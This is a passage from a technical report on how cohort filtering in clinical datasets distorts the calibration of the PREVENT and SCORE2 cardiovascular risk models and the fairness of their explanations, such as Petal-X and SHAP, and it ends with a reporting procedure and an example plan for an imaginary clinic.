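| 62 studies worldwide | More than 6.4 million | No cardiovascular disease at the start | None listed | Described as accurate overall |

**Gauen and colleagues** started with 1,068,423 Kaiser members aged 20 to 39 and removed 2,035 for prior disease. They then removed 798,623, or 75% of the rest, because a required value was missing or out of range, even though they accepted cholesterol and kidney results up to six years old. Kaiser's guidelines recommend testing healthy people of this age only every four to six years. Members also qualified after six months of membership, so many recent joiners may not have had time to be tested. The team also removed 24,198 people whose race or ethnicity was unknown or outside the study's four groups.

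Among members in their thirties, PREVENT predicted only 54% of the events that occurred in Black adults, while its predictions for the other three groups were close to correct on average. Adding neighbourhood deprivation to the model raised the figure for Black adults only to 55%. The result was similar when the team accepted only laboratory values from the previous two years, but that check compares people with older and newer tests, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is for people with none.

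Suppose a quarter of Black members in their thirties had complete records, with a predicted-to-observed ratio of 0.54, and the other three-quarters had the same average predicted risk. If PREVENT was exactly right for the people left out, the ratio for all Black members in their thirties would be 0.82, which is still a clear underestimate. For the filter to explain the whole underestimate, the people left out would need to have had 28% fewer events than PREVENT predicted. That is possible if untested young people are unusually healthy, but there is no evidence for it, and at Duke calibration was worse when researchers kept patients with incomplete records.

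The ratios near 1 might not hold once members without complete records are included. For example, if White members without complete records had 1.3 times as many events as predicted, the ratio for all White members would fall from 0.96 to 0.81.

The C statistics in this study ranged from 0.68 to 0.72 across the four groups, lower than in most tests of PREVENT. Case mix explains much of the difference. The patients' ages had a standard deviation of 2.9 years, compared with 11.8 years among the White adults in Au and colleagues' study. PREVENT's weight for age is about 0.78 per decade, so age alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.23 in the younger sample and 0.92 in the other.

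**Au and colleagues** used looser rules. They set no limit on BMI, kept people with no recorded BMI, and treated everyone without a smoking record, about 30% of the cohort, as a non-smoker. The smoking assumption lowers predicted risk. However, 7.4% of the White adults were recorded as smokers, and if smoking was equally common among those with no record, the assumption would have lowered the average prediction by only about 2%, too little to explain why PREVENT underestimated risk in White adults by 16%.

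The same assumption can't explain the overestimate in Asian adults, since correcting it would raise their predictions further.

Cho and colleagues found that PREVENT underestimated the risk of atherosclerotic disease at Mass General Brigham, Mount Sinai and Vanderbilt, but came close to the observed rate at Penn Medicine. The average predicted risk was 5% or 6% in each system. PREVENT had better overall calibration than the Pooled Cohort Equations at Penn and worse at Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai.

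The size of the error also differed by sex. PREVENT underestimated risk more in women at Mass General Brigham (a "discordance" of −81%) and Vanderbilt (−55.5%), but more in men at Mount Sinai (−41%). The American College of Cardiology doesn't define discordance. If it is the shortfall as a percentage of predicted risk, −81% means a calibration ratio of 0.55. If it is a percentage of observed risk, the ratio would be 0.19, which seems too low to be plausible.

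It is hard to tell how much the filters contributed. Duke alone had about 400,000 eligible patients, so a total of 270,320 across four large systems suggests the researchers required fairly complete records. The systems may also differ in how many prior heart attacks their records miss and how many later ones happen at other hospitals, both of which affect calibration.

Neuen and colleagues had by far the most data, with about 300,000 cardiovascular events over 5.5 years. The data came from 44 cohorts and 18 international trials, with the trials contributing 53,002 people, under 1% of the total. PREVENT predicted heart failure especially well, and adding a measure of protein in the urine improved its predictions.

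The Pooled Cohort Equations probably predicted about twice the risk that occurred, although NYU Langone Health reports that they predicted about half. PREVENT's estimates are much lower than the older model's, so if the older model had predicted only half the true risk, PREVENT could not have been well calibrated.

PREVENT ranked people by risk more accurately in studies of lower-risk populations. The researchers see this as support for using it in primary care, where risks range from very low to high. Case mix could explain part of the difference, because trials often recruit only people at raised risk. Calculating the model-based concordance in each of the 62 studies would show how much.

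The pooled result is consistent with the errors at individual hospitals, since overestimates in some datasets can cancel underestimates in others. It also doesn't rule out errors among people with incomplete records. Trials have few missing values because staff measure nearly everyone at the start, but trials make up too little of the data to show how PREVENT performs when nobody is excluded for lacking a blood test.

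## How does filtering affect the fairness of explanations built on the sample?

Developers also use the people left after filtering to build explanations, which help a patient or doctor see why a score is high or low. An explanation describes the model's output, so researchers can check it without waiting ten years to see who has a heart attack. They can also check it for people the filters removed, if those people's measurements are on record. The developers of Petal-X, a visual explanation of SCORE2, checked it only on the people they kept.

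### Surrogate models and Shapley values

A surrogate model is a simpler, easier-to-read model, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree, that approximates another model's outputs. Developers fit it to the original model's scores for a group of people. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's. A global surrogate covers everyone, while a local one covers only people similar to a particular patient. LIME, a widely used local method, generates many variations on the patient's measurements, runs the original model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to variations closest to the patient's actual measurements.

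Shapley values come from game theory and divide one person's score among the predictors. SHAP, the usual software, compares the patient with a reference group, known as the background data. It keeps the patient's own values for some predictors and fills in the rest from people in the background, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. Comparing the average score with and without the patient's own blood pressure gives an effect for pressure. That effect can depend on which other predictors already have the patient's values, so the method takes a weighted average over every combination:

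φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the Shapley value of predictor j, p is the number of predictors, and v(S) is the average score when the predictors in the set S have the patient's values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out predictor j. The patient's Shapley values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the background average.

A filter can therefore change a surrogate model by changing the people developers fit it to, and a Shapley value by changing the people the software compares the patient with.

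### What counts as a fair explanation?

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call an explanation method fair if its fidelity is equally high for every protected group, such as men and women. They measure the fidelity gap, the difference in fidelity between groups.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, instead require that two people who match on everything relevant to the prediction get the same explanation, whatever their sex or race. The two definitions can conflict. SCORE2 has separate weights for men and women, so a faithful explanation will differ between a man and a woman with identical measurements. Popoola and Sheppard's condition allows this only if sex counts as relevant.

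An explanation may also work less well for the people the filter removed than for those it kept. A surrogate could have equal fidelity for men and women in the analysis sample but poor fidelity for anyone whose blood pressure is above the filter's limit. The target population includes those people, so an explanation that fails for them is unfair to them even if it is equally faithful for both sexes in the sample.

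Fidelity is also a limited standard, because a faithful surrogate reproduces the original model's errors (Burger 2026, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*). If SCORE2 underestimates risk in some group, a perfectly faithful explanation of it will make the low score look well founded.

### How Petal-X explains SCORE2

SCORE2 starts with a weighted sum of predictors but then passes it through several logarithms and exponentials, which few patients could follow. For *Petal-X*, Rojo and colleagues replaced this with a plain weighted sum. They merged total and HDL cholesterol into non-HDL cholesterol (total minus HDL) and rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1:

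z = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

They took the limits mostly from the European score charts and the official risk app:

| Measurement | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 70 |
| Systolic pressure | 100 mm Hg | 180 mm Hg |
| Non-HDL cholesterol | 3 mmol/L | 7 mmol/L |
| Total cholesterol | 3 mmol/L | 9 mmol/L |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.7 mmol/L | 2.5 mmol/L |

Smoking is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. The researchers then calculated SCORE2 for the 1,762 Framingham participants who had passed the filters, using the version for moderate-risk countries, and fitted one surrogate to the 713 men and another to the 1,049 women:

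Men: risk = 0.087 × z(age) + 0.058 × z(pressure) + 0.037 × smoking + 0.022 × z(non-HDL)

Women: risk = 0.060 × z(age) + 0.037 × z(pressure) + 0.025 × smoking + 0.004 × z(non-HDL)

A 50-year-old man has a systolic pressure of 140, smokes, and has a non-HDL cholesterol of 4.2. His rescaled values are 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 0.3, and his risk is 0.017 + 0.029 + 0.037 + 0.007, or 9.0%. SCORE2's own formula gives 7.6% if his HDL cholesterol is 1.3.

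Petal-X draws the sum as a flower with a petal for each risk factor. A petal's angle represents the factor's weight and its length represents the patient's value, so its area represents the factor's contribution to the risk. To make the angles easier to read, Rojo and colleagues divided the petals into equal lobes that people can count, ten for men and eleven for women.

The equations have no constant. When the researchers included one, it was negative, which would have given a negative risk to someone at the bottom of every range. Without a constant, the equations give that person a risk of zero, whereas SCORE2 gives 1.3% for a man and 0.7% for a woman.

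Rojo and colleagues judged fidelity mainly by Spearman's correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rank people in the same order. Their benchmark was the printed score chart that doctors already use, which is itself a simplified version of SCORE2. These are the results for men, with errors in percentage points of risk:

| | Score chart | Fitted surrogate | Petal-X as drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
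| Spearman's correlation | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.962 |
| R² | 0.907 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

For women, the correlation was 0.964 for the surrogate and 0.949 for the chart. The researchers concluded that the surrogates were faithful enough. The correlations support that conclusion for ranking, but a rank correlation would be unchanged if every prediction doubled, and the old chart did slightly better than the surrogate in men on both measures of error. The correlations for men and women differ by 0.005, so there is almost no fidelity gap between the sexes within the sample.

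### The filter's limits set the weights

Because of the rescaling, each weight is the change in predicted risk when a measurement goes from the bottom to the top of its permitted range. The men's weight of 0.058 for systolic pressure means that a man at 180 mm Hg has a predicted risk 5.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical man at 100, or 0.0725 points per mm Hg. With PREVENT's limits of 90 to 200 and the same slope, the weight would have been 0.080, because the range would have been 110 mm Hg wide instead of 80.

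| Permitted range for systolic pressure | Weight for pressure (men) | Position relative to age (0.087) and smoking (0.037) |
|---|---|---|
| 100–150 | 0.036 | Just below smoking |
| 100–180 (used in Petal-X) | 0.058 | Between smoking and age |
| 90–200 (PREVENT's limits) | 0.080 | Just below age |
| 90–210 | 0.087 | Equal to age |

Each extra mm Hg has the same effect on risk in every row. If a patient sees a wide pressure petal and concludes that blood pressure matters almost as much as age, that conclusion is partly a result of the filter's width. Smoking is especially hard to compare with the other factors because it's a yes-or-no variable, so a wider filter can't increase its weight. In practice, developers who changed the limits would refit the model, which would also change the slopes slightly.

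The same effect occurs with age, whose limits Rojo and colleagues did change. If the same slope were applied over SCORE2's own age range of 40 to 69, the men's weight for age would be 0.101 instead of 0.087. Age looks less important in Petal-X partly because few people under 45 attended a Massachusetts clinic decades ago.

The lower limits also set the point where the surrogate's risk reaches zero. Lowering the minimum pressure from 100 to 90, with the same slope, would add 0.7 percentage points to every man's predicted risk and make every pressure petal larger.

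One distortion in the picture comes from rounding to whole lobes, not from filtering. The women's weight for cholesterol is 0.004, too small for one of ten lobes, so Rojo and colleagues added an eleventh. Cholesterol then received a whole lobe, which represents a weight of 0.011, nearly three times the fitted value.

The rounding brings the picture closer to SCORE2. For a non-smoking 60-year-old woman with a systolic pressure of 130 and an HDL cholesterol of 1.5, raising non-HDL cholesterol from 3 to 7 adds about 1.3 points of risk under SCORE2's formula, 1.1 under the drawn weight and only 0.4 under the fitted weight. The fitted weight is probably too low because the equation has no constant. Forcing the risk to zero at the bottom of the ranges pushes the other weights down, and much of that reduction seems to have fallen on the cholesterol weight.

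### What happens outside the limits?

A petal can't have a negative length, so Petal-X works only for people at or above every minimum. A 42-year-old is in SCORE2's target population, but their rescaled age is (42 − 45) / 25, or −0.12, which can't be drawn. Above the maximum, a petal would run past the edge of the printed grid.

The surrogate's equation still gives a number for these people, which can be compared with the one from SCORE2's formula. The table compares the two for four men, all with total cholesterol of 5.5 and HDL cholesterol of 1.3.

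| Man | Within Petal-X's limits? | SCORE2 | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, smoker, systolic pressure 140 | Yes | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| 67, smoker, systolic pressure 175 | Yes | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| 67, smoker, systolic pressure 195 | No | 25.4% | 18.9% |
| 42, non-smoker, systolic pressure 120 | No | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The surrogate is a straight line and SCORE2 curves upwards, so the surrogate underestimates risk when it is high. Within the limits, the error for the 67-year-old is already 3.9 points, and it grows to 6.5 points at a pressure of 195. The average error is only 1.1 points because most of the men in the sample weren't at such high risk.

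Burger's general rule is that if analysts split the people they test a surrogate on into separate regions, the overall squared error is the average of the regional errors, weighted by each region's share of people. In an artificial dataset, Burger's surrogates had an average squared error of 0.109 close to the point they were meant to explain, compared with 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Few test points were close to the target, so the larger error there had little effect on the total.

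A filter reduces the excluded region's share of the sample to zero. Suppose a third of a model's target population lies outside the filter's limits, and the surrogate's root mean squared error is 4 points there and 1.5 points inside. Researchers who test only inside the limits would report an error of 1.5 points, but the error for the whole population would be √(⅔ × 1.5² + ⅓ × 4²), or 2.6 points.

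Rojo and colleagues could have tested this for SCORE2 without new patients by running both formulas on the people they had removed for out-of-range values.

### The test with 88 students

Rojo and colleagues compared Petal-X with the printed score chart in a randomised experiment at the University of Maribor in Slovenia. The participants were nursing students, nearly all in their final undergraduate year, and all but one had experience with chronically ill patients. Of the 107 who finished, the analysis included 88, of whom 50 used Petal-X and 38 used the chart. For each of four patients, participants had to work out the risk, pick the changeable risk factors that contributed most and least, and choose which of two changes (such as stopping smoking or lowering blood pressure) would reduce the risk more.

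Petal-X users were faster at the two comparison tasks, by a median of 10.2 seconds for ranking the factors and 4.1 seconds for choosing a change. They also made slightly fewer errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were worse at working out the total risk, with an average error of 5.4 compared with 2.7 for chart users. This version of Petal-X didn't print the total, so its users had to estimate it from the petals, while chart users only had to find it on the chart. The paper suggests adding the total. Ratings of transparency, trust and willingness to use the tool again did not differ significantly.

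The result supports Petal-X as a quick way to compare risk factors, at least for nursing students. It doesn't cover patients, the tool's ultimate intended users. All the example patients came from the filtered Framingham sample, and the researchers kept only those with at least two risk factors to improve, so no participant had to interpret a petal that ran off the grid or a flower for someone with little to change.

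Rojo and colleagues also filtered their own participants, dropping 19 people whose answers on the trust scale were all the same or contradicted each other, such as agreeing that the system was both reliable and deceptive. They then used the same scale to compare trust in the two tools. If one tool confused more people than the other, this filter would have hidden some of the difference. They don't report how many of the 19 had used Petal-X.

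### How the background changes a Shapley value

For a weighted sum, the Shapley formula becomes very simple. Giving a predictor the patient's value instead of the background's changes the average score by the weight times the difference, whichever other predictors already have the patient's values. So, if the predictors are independent:

Shapley value = weight × (patient's value − average value in the background)

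Petal-X gives a slope for systolic pressure in men of 0.0725 points per mm Hg. If the background average is 131, a pressure of 140 adds 9 × 0.0725, or 0.65 points, to a man's risk. If the developers then apply an age limit that removes the oldest 30% of people, whose pressure averaged 143, the average among the rest is 126, and his pressure adds 14 × 0.0725, or 1.0 points. The contribution from pressure grows by more than half, although his blood pressure, his score and the model are unchanged.

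A man's blood pressure of 128 lowers his predicted risk by 0.2 points relative to the original background but raises it by 0.1 points relative to the filtered one. A doctor might tell him that his blood pressure is helping him in the first case and hurting him in the second.

Explanations can become unfair when a filter affects groups unequally. Suppose developers use a separate background for each of two groups, and blood pressure averages 131 in both. A filter for complete records lowers the average to 126 in one group and leaves it at 131 in the other. Two men with identical measurements and scores, one from each group, would then get blood pressure contributions of 1.0 and 0.65 points, solely because of which records were complete. With one shared background, they would get the same explanation, though it might not be relevant to both.

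Hwang and colleagues argue that different backgrounds define different Shapley values, which are answers to different questions. On that view, the explanation based on the filtered sample correctly compares the man with people in that sample. He and his doctor are misled if they take it as a comparison with people in general.

The formula is exact even for related predictors if SHAP fills in the missing values independently of the patient's other measurements, as in the method that Hwang and colleagues studied. Another version fills them in from people who resemble the patient. In that version, age and blood pressure share credit because they rise together, so a filter that weakens the link between them would also change how the credit is divided.

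Filtering does not always affect explanations. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice of reference data as negligible when the data has the same distribution as the model's training data, but cites earlier work in which skewed reference data badly distorted explanations. In a more worrying case, *VARSHAP* (2025) reports that changing how one group's measurements related to the outcome in simulated patients also changed the explanation for a patient far from that group, and one predictor's contribution went from positive to negative. However, the researchers trained separate models on the original and changed data, so some of the difference may have come from the model instead of the reference data.

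Filling in missing values can also bias explanations. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* that imputation changes the relationships between predictors on which Shapley values depend, and that the resulting bias persisted across the standard methods they tried. They cite *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) as evidence that different imputation methods lead to systematically different Shapley values. In their clinical data, imputation could give a larger error than using only the one site with complete records.

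Their alternative defines the Shapley values for a stated target population and gives more weight to complete records that resemble that population. It also uses outcomes and partial measurements from other sites to improve precision. In simulations, this reduced the mean squared error to between a third and an eighth of that from one site alone. These Shapley values measure how much each predictor adds to a model's overall accuracy, so the method doesn't directly correct explanations of individual patients' scores. It also assumes that sites with missing predictors resemble the target population once analysts account for the measurements both have. Like the weighting in the previous section, it can't represent people whom a fixed rule has removed entirely.

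### Measured gaps between groups

Two studies in 2022 first measured whether explanations work equally well for different groups. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on four public datasets, made four kinds of explanation for each, and tested the explanations on people held back from the same data. The only clinical dataset, MIMIC, covers 21,139 intensive-care patients, and the models predicted who would die there. These are the differences in fidelity between men and women, in percentage points:

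| Explanation | Model explained | Gap in accuracy | Gap in C statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Logistic regression | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| LIME | Neural network | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Additive model (global surrogate) | Logistic regression | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Additive model (global surrogate) | Neural network | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Decision tree (global surrogate) | Logistic regression | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Decision tree (global surrogate) | Neural network | 2.0 | 3.0 |

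Accuracy here is the share of people for whom the explanation and the model predict the same outcome. The gap for the same decision tree is 1.2 points by that measure and 8.1 by the C statistic, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. Gaps were much larger in data on whether law students passed the bar exam, where LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below average when it explained a neural network.

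Balancing group sizes doesn't reliably make explanations fairer. When the researchers made the groups equal in size in the data used to fit the decision trees, the gaps didn't shrink significantly overall, and one of the gaps in MIMIC grew. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

SHAP's gap was zero in this study when the explanation used every predictor. Shapley values and the background average add up to the model's score by construction, so the explanation matches the score for every patient. The test therefore can't show how a filter affects the explanation. In the blood pressure example, contributions of 0.65 and 1.0 points would both pass, because the background average changes to compensate.

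Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, found that SHAP was among the methods most prone to group differences. This seems to contradict Balagopalan and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. For complex models, Dai and colleagues added noise to all but the few predictors that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how much the prediction changed. The contributions in an explanation can add up correctly even when it ranks the wrong predictors first. Balagopalan and colleagues also found gaps between groups for SHAP when they limited it to fewer predictors, as people often do to keep explanations short.

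In later work on a different kind of explanation, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models that turn SHAP values into written explanations for people whom a model had turned down, for example for a loan. The language models made plausible but false statements more often for some groups, because measurements that triggered these errors were more common in those groups. A more faithful language model removed this gap. The explanations also differed between groups in how much they explained and how negative they sounded when the prompt included the person's protected attribute, but these gaps mostly disappeared without it.

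The texts in that study also compared each person with the average among accepted applicants. One described an applicant's 48-month loan as far longer than the typical 18 months. A written explanation of a heart risk score could use an average in the same way, and the patient could not tell whether that average came from a filtered sample.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) measures how well explanations of text classifiers agree with the reasons people give, and defines the "explanation fairness gap" as the largest difference in agreement between groups. The classifier trained both to hide demographic information and to match human reasons had the smallest gap. Agreement with human reasons differs from fidelity, since a model may reach its output for reasons no person would give.

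*Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* compared the average size of SHAP values across racial and ethnic groups. Most of the top predictors showed no significant difference, which the paper presents as support for the model's fairness. One exception was the length of a patient's record. Filtering for complete records selects patients on nearly the same property, so it could plausibly change the comparison for record length more than the others. Similar averages also don't show that the explanations are equally faithful or useful for each group.

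### Has anyone tested cohort filters directly?

No published study seems to have changed the filters on a clinical cohort and measured the effect on the fairness of explanations. In the closest study, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two groups. They removed everyone in the disadvantaged group whose value on one predictor fell below a threshold, which amounts to range restriction applied to one group only. They then trained a model on the remaining people and tested LIME's explanations on the full population.

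With the full range in the training data, explanation fidelity for a neural network differed by 0.18 percentage points between the two groups. When the training data covered only 20% of the disadvantaged group's range, the gap was 4.46 points if the network used group membership as a predictor and 0.84 points if it didn't. Randomly reducing the disadvantaged group from 50% of the training data to 5% left the gap at 0.19 points for the network that ignored group membership. In this simulation, restricting the disadvantaged group's range widened the gap more than randomly removing most of its members.

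The result held only partly on real data. Mhasawade and colleagues used census records to predict income and removed men who worked more than a set number of hours a week. Restoring the full range of hours reduced the gap from 4.61 to 2.94 points in one neural network but increased it from 0.50 to 2.93 in another. The networks differed in whether they used sex as a predictor.

Their experiment also differs from the reuse of a clinical model because the filter changed the training data, so the model itself may have become worse for the disadvantaged group. Researchers who reuse SCORE2 or PREVENT do not change the model, so the filter can affect only the explanation. The effect could be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

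A direct test would keep a published model fixed and build the same type of explanation on several differently filtered versions of one cohort. The NHANES survey would suit this test, which needs no follow-up data, because it includes people outside PREVENT's limits.

| Sample used to build the explanation | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the target population, with gaps imputed | The benchmark |
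| People with complete records | Effect of complete-case analysis |
| People with values inside the limits | Effect of range restriction |
| People who pass both filters | Effect of the usual practice |
| A random sample of the same size as the previous one | Effect of simply having fewer people |

Researchers would fit a surrogate to each sample and also use each sample as the background for Shapley values. They would test every explanation on the same held-out people from the whole target population, including those the filters remove. For surrogates, they would mainly report the average error in percentage points, broken down by sex, race and age, and separately for people the filters keep and people they remove. For Shapley values, they would mainly report how often a person's most important factor changes, or a contribution switches between raising and lowering the risk.

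Some changes in the explanations would happen by chance. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same person, drawing a new background of 100 people each time, and the top-ranked factors often changed. Two runs for one loan applicant had no top-three factor in common. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 17 mm Hg, the average of 100 randomly chosen people will typically differ from the full sample's average by about 1.7 mm Hg. The 5 mm Hg shift in the earlier example would be clearly larger than this chance variation, but a 1 mm Hg shift would not. To detect a shift that small, researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure many times or use the full sample as the background.

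People with missing values pose the hardest problem, because PREVENT has no true score for them. To get around this, researchers could hide some values of people with complete records, as Mühlemann and colleagues did, but in the pattern seen among real patients, and then apply the complete-records filter. They would then know the true score of everyone the filter removed. They would still have to assume that untested people resemble tested people with similar records, which Harris and colleagues dispute.

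## How should a filtered cohort be built and reported?

Researchers can avoid much of the trouble described so far by settling on their filters before they open the dataset and recording every patient the filters remove. The procedure has eight steps.

### Before opening the data

Before seeing the data, the team writes down whom the score is for, when someone will use it and for what decision. Otherwise, the team will be tempted to define the target population as whoever has complete records.

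Next, the team lists every filter and labels each one as an eligibility rule or a data loss. A filter is a data loss if a new test would let the model score the patients it removes. The results are still meant to cover those patients, so the team has to find out how they differ from the patients who remain. This is much harder when a single step mixes both kinds of filter, as in Petal-X.

The team should apply the eligibility rules before any other filters, so that the number of patients left after the last rule is the size of the target population. It should count patients separately, as "eligibility unknown", when the data needed to apply a rule are missing. For example, a doctor deciding on a statin uses PREVENT only for patients with an LDL cholesterol of 70–189 mg/dL, so the eligibility of a patient without an LDL test is unknown.

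The third step is to set range limits only for variables that the chosen equation uses, because limits on other variables remove people without making the equation's inputs more reliable.

### Counting who drops out

At each filtering step, the team counts the people removed, broken down by age, sex, race and insurance. People whose race or insurance is unknown need their own category because they often have the sparsest records.

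Most flow charts give only the total number of patients at each step. Ellen, Matos and colleagues, in *Participant Flow Diagrams for Health Equity in AI Research*, propose a diagram that also shows the make-up of the group after each step. Their example is a model to detect dangerously low blood oxygen that a fingertip sensor has missed, which happens more often in patients with darker skin. Training the model requires an arterial blood test to establish the true oxygen level. In intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, dropping patients without that test cut the share of Black patients from 9.1% to 6.1%, so the filter disproportionately removed the patients who most needed the model.

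Several of the same researchers then wrote free software that draws the diagram. In *Equiflow*, Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on eICU, a database of intensive-care patients from more than 200 American hospitals. Their example is a hypothetical study of whether troponin predicts death in patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and no known heart disease. Of the 126,750 patients in the database, 117,489 had no known heart disease, 17,161 of those had sepsis, and 1,094 of those had a troponin result.

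Equiflow measures the change at each step with the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. The troponin filter raised the average age from 64.6 to 69.1, with standard deviations of 15.5 and 13.2. These combine to about 14.4, so the standardised difference is 4.5 / 14.4, or about 0.3. Ellen and colleagues suggest treating anything above 0.1 as potentially meaningful.

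Selecting patients with sepsis caused the largest shift in the example, raising the average severity score from 56.2 to 69.0, a standardised difference of 0.5. This shift is harmless because the study is about sepsis, so its patients should be sicker. The troponin filter produced smaller differences (0.3 for age and severity, 0.2 for race), but they matter more because that filter is a form of data loss. Equiflow can't distinguish the two kinds of filter, so the researchers have to label them.

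The published counts also show how many patients of each group the troponin filter kept:

| Race or ethnicity | Patients with sepsis | With a troponin result | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13,387 | 933 | 7.0% |
| Black | 1,810 | 102 | 5.6% |
| Hispanic | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Asian | 333 | 10 | 3.0% |
| Native American | 143 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Other or unknown | 822 | 33 | 4.0% |

The filter kept White patients at more than four times the rate of Hispanic patients, which is hard to guess from a standardised difference of 0.2. Ellen and colleagues link this difference to known disparities in heart testing. However, in an analysis they cite of 37 million emergency visits, Hispanic patients' odds of getting a troponin test were only about 8% lower than White patients' odds, whereas in eICU their odds of having a result were 78% lower. Most of the gap probably has another cause, perhaps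 that hospitals with many Hispanic patients supplied few troponin results to the database. Counting the excluded patients at each hospital would test this.

Summing the groups at every step also catches mistakes. The paper's counts of women and men after the heart-disease filter add up to 122,219, but only 117,489 patients remained.

### Comparing the people kept with the people dropped

A cohort's characteristics can change little from one filtering step to the next even when the patients removed differ greatly from those kept. Ellen and colleagues' second example uses the Boston records to study kidney function and death in intensive care. One filter removed about 4,000 of 65,366 patients because they had no creatinine result or stayed less than 12 hours. The share who died in intensive care fell from 7.5% to 6.7%, a standardised difference of 0.03.

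But the same counts imply that 743 of the patients removed had died, or about 18.5%, compared with 6.7% of those kept. The standardised difference between these two groups is about 0.36. Equiflow's figure is much smaller because it compares the cohort before and after filtering, and 94% of the patients are in both. The paper notes that short stays may include rapidly fatal illness. But the filter combines an eligibility rule with a loss of data, so readers can't tell how many of the 743 simply lacked a blood test.

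The fifth step is therefore to compare the people kept with similar people who were dropped, including any recorded later outcomes. If the dropped people had more events, imputation or weighting may correct part of the error, but the team can't assume either will correct all of it.

It also helps to compare the first cohort with the last. Five filters could each shift the average age by a standardised difference of 0.08, below the 0.1 threshold, but together shift it by about 0.4.

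### Other filters, explanations and patients with no score

The sixth step is to repeat the analysis under other reasonable filters. The team should choose the alternatives in advance and report every result, since otherwise it could pick the cohort in which the model looks best. A finding that changes with the filter, like the difference between the sexes in the Guangzhou surgery study, shouldn't go into a paper's conclusion without a warning.

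If the tool comes with an explanation, the seventh step is to test that explanation on the people the filters removed. The team can score people with out-of-range values directly. To stand in for people with missing values, it can use complete records with some values hidden.

The last step is to decide what the tool will show for a patient it cannot score. A blank is risky because a busy doctor may treat it as a low score. Depending on the missing value, the tool could name the test the patient needs, show the range of scores consistent with the known measurements, or switch to a model that doesn't need the value. The team should make this choice before the tool goes into use, because the chosen fallbacks need testing.

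### A plan for an imaginary clinic

Eastgate is an imaginary American family clinic that wants to use PREVENT to decide who should start a blood-pressure drug. It will test the model on visits from 2015, using outcomes up to the end of 2025. Its plan fits on a page:

| Step | Eastgate's plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Target population | Adults aged 30–79 with stage 1 hypertension, no known cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease, and no blood-pressure drug, at the visit where the doctor diagnoses hypertension |
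| 2. Filters | Eligibility: the criteria in step 1, counting any earlier diagnosis on file, however old. Data loss: no cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, creatinine or smoking status from the three years before the visit |
| 3. Range limits | Total cholesterol 130–320 mg/dL, HDL cholesterol 20–100 mg/dL, eGFR 15–120. No BMI limit, because the equation doesn't use BMI. Move other values to the nearest limit and report those patients separately |
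| 4. Counts | Losses at every step by age band, sex, race and insurance, with "not recorded" as a category |
| 5. Comparison | Cardiovascular events among people kept and people dropped, matched on age, sex and blood pressure |
| 6. Repeats | Main analysis with imputed values. Repeat with complete records only, with blood tests up to five years old, and without people on statins |
| 7. Explanations | Test the chart of risk factors on patients with out-of-range values, and on complete records with the blood results hidden |
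| 8. No score | Name the missing test and offer to order it. Never list the patient as below the 7.5% threshold |

Suppose 2,000 patients meet the eligibility rules, and 1,100 of them have complete records. The clinic's counts by insurance might look like this:

| Insurance | Target population | Complete records | Share kept | Events among people kept | Events among people dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
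| Private or Medicare | 1,200 | 840 | 70% | 42 (5.0%) | 18 (5.0%) |
| Medicaid | 500 | 200 | 40% | 14 (7.0%) | 27 (9.0%) |
| None | 300 | 60 | 20% | 4 (6.7%) | 24 (10.0%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,100 | 55% | 60 (5.5%) | 69 (7.7%) |

Among patients with private insurance or Medicare, the filter seems to do little harm beyond reducing precision. In the other two groups, it removes more people, and those it removes had more events. A study of only complete records would estimate the event rate at 5.5%, but the rate in the target population is 6.5%.

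### What the reporting standards require

Two international standards cover parts of this procedure. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging whether such a study is biased and whether it applies to the reader's own patients.

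| | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Describe the target population, the eligibility criteria and how representative the data are | Did the inclusions and exclusions produce a representative dataset? |
| Flow | Describe how participants moved through the study, with and without the outcome, and report differences between key demographic groups | No separate question |
| Missing data | Describe how the study handled missing data, and give reasons for leaving any out | Did the analysis handle people with missing data appropriately? |

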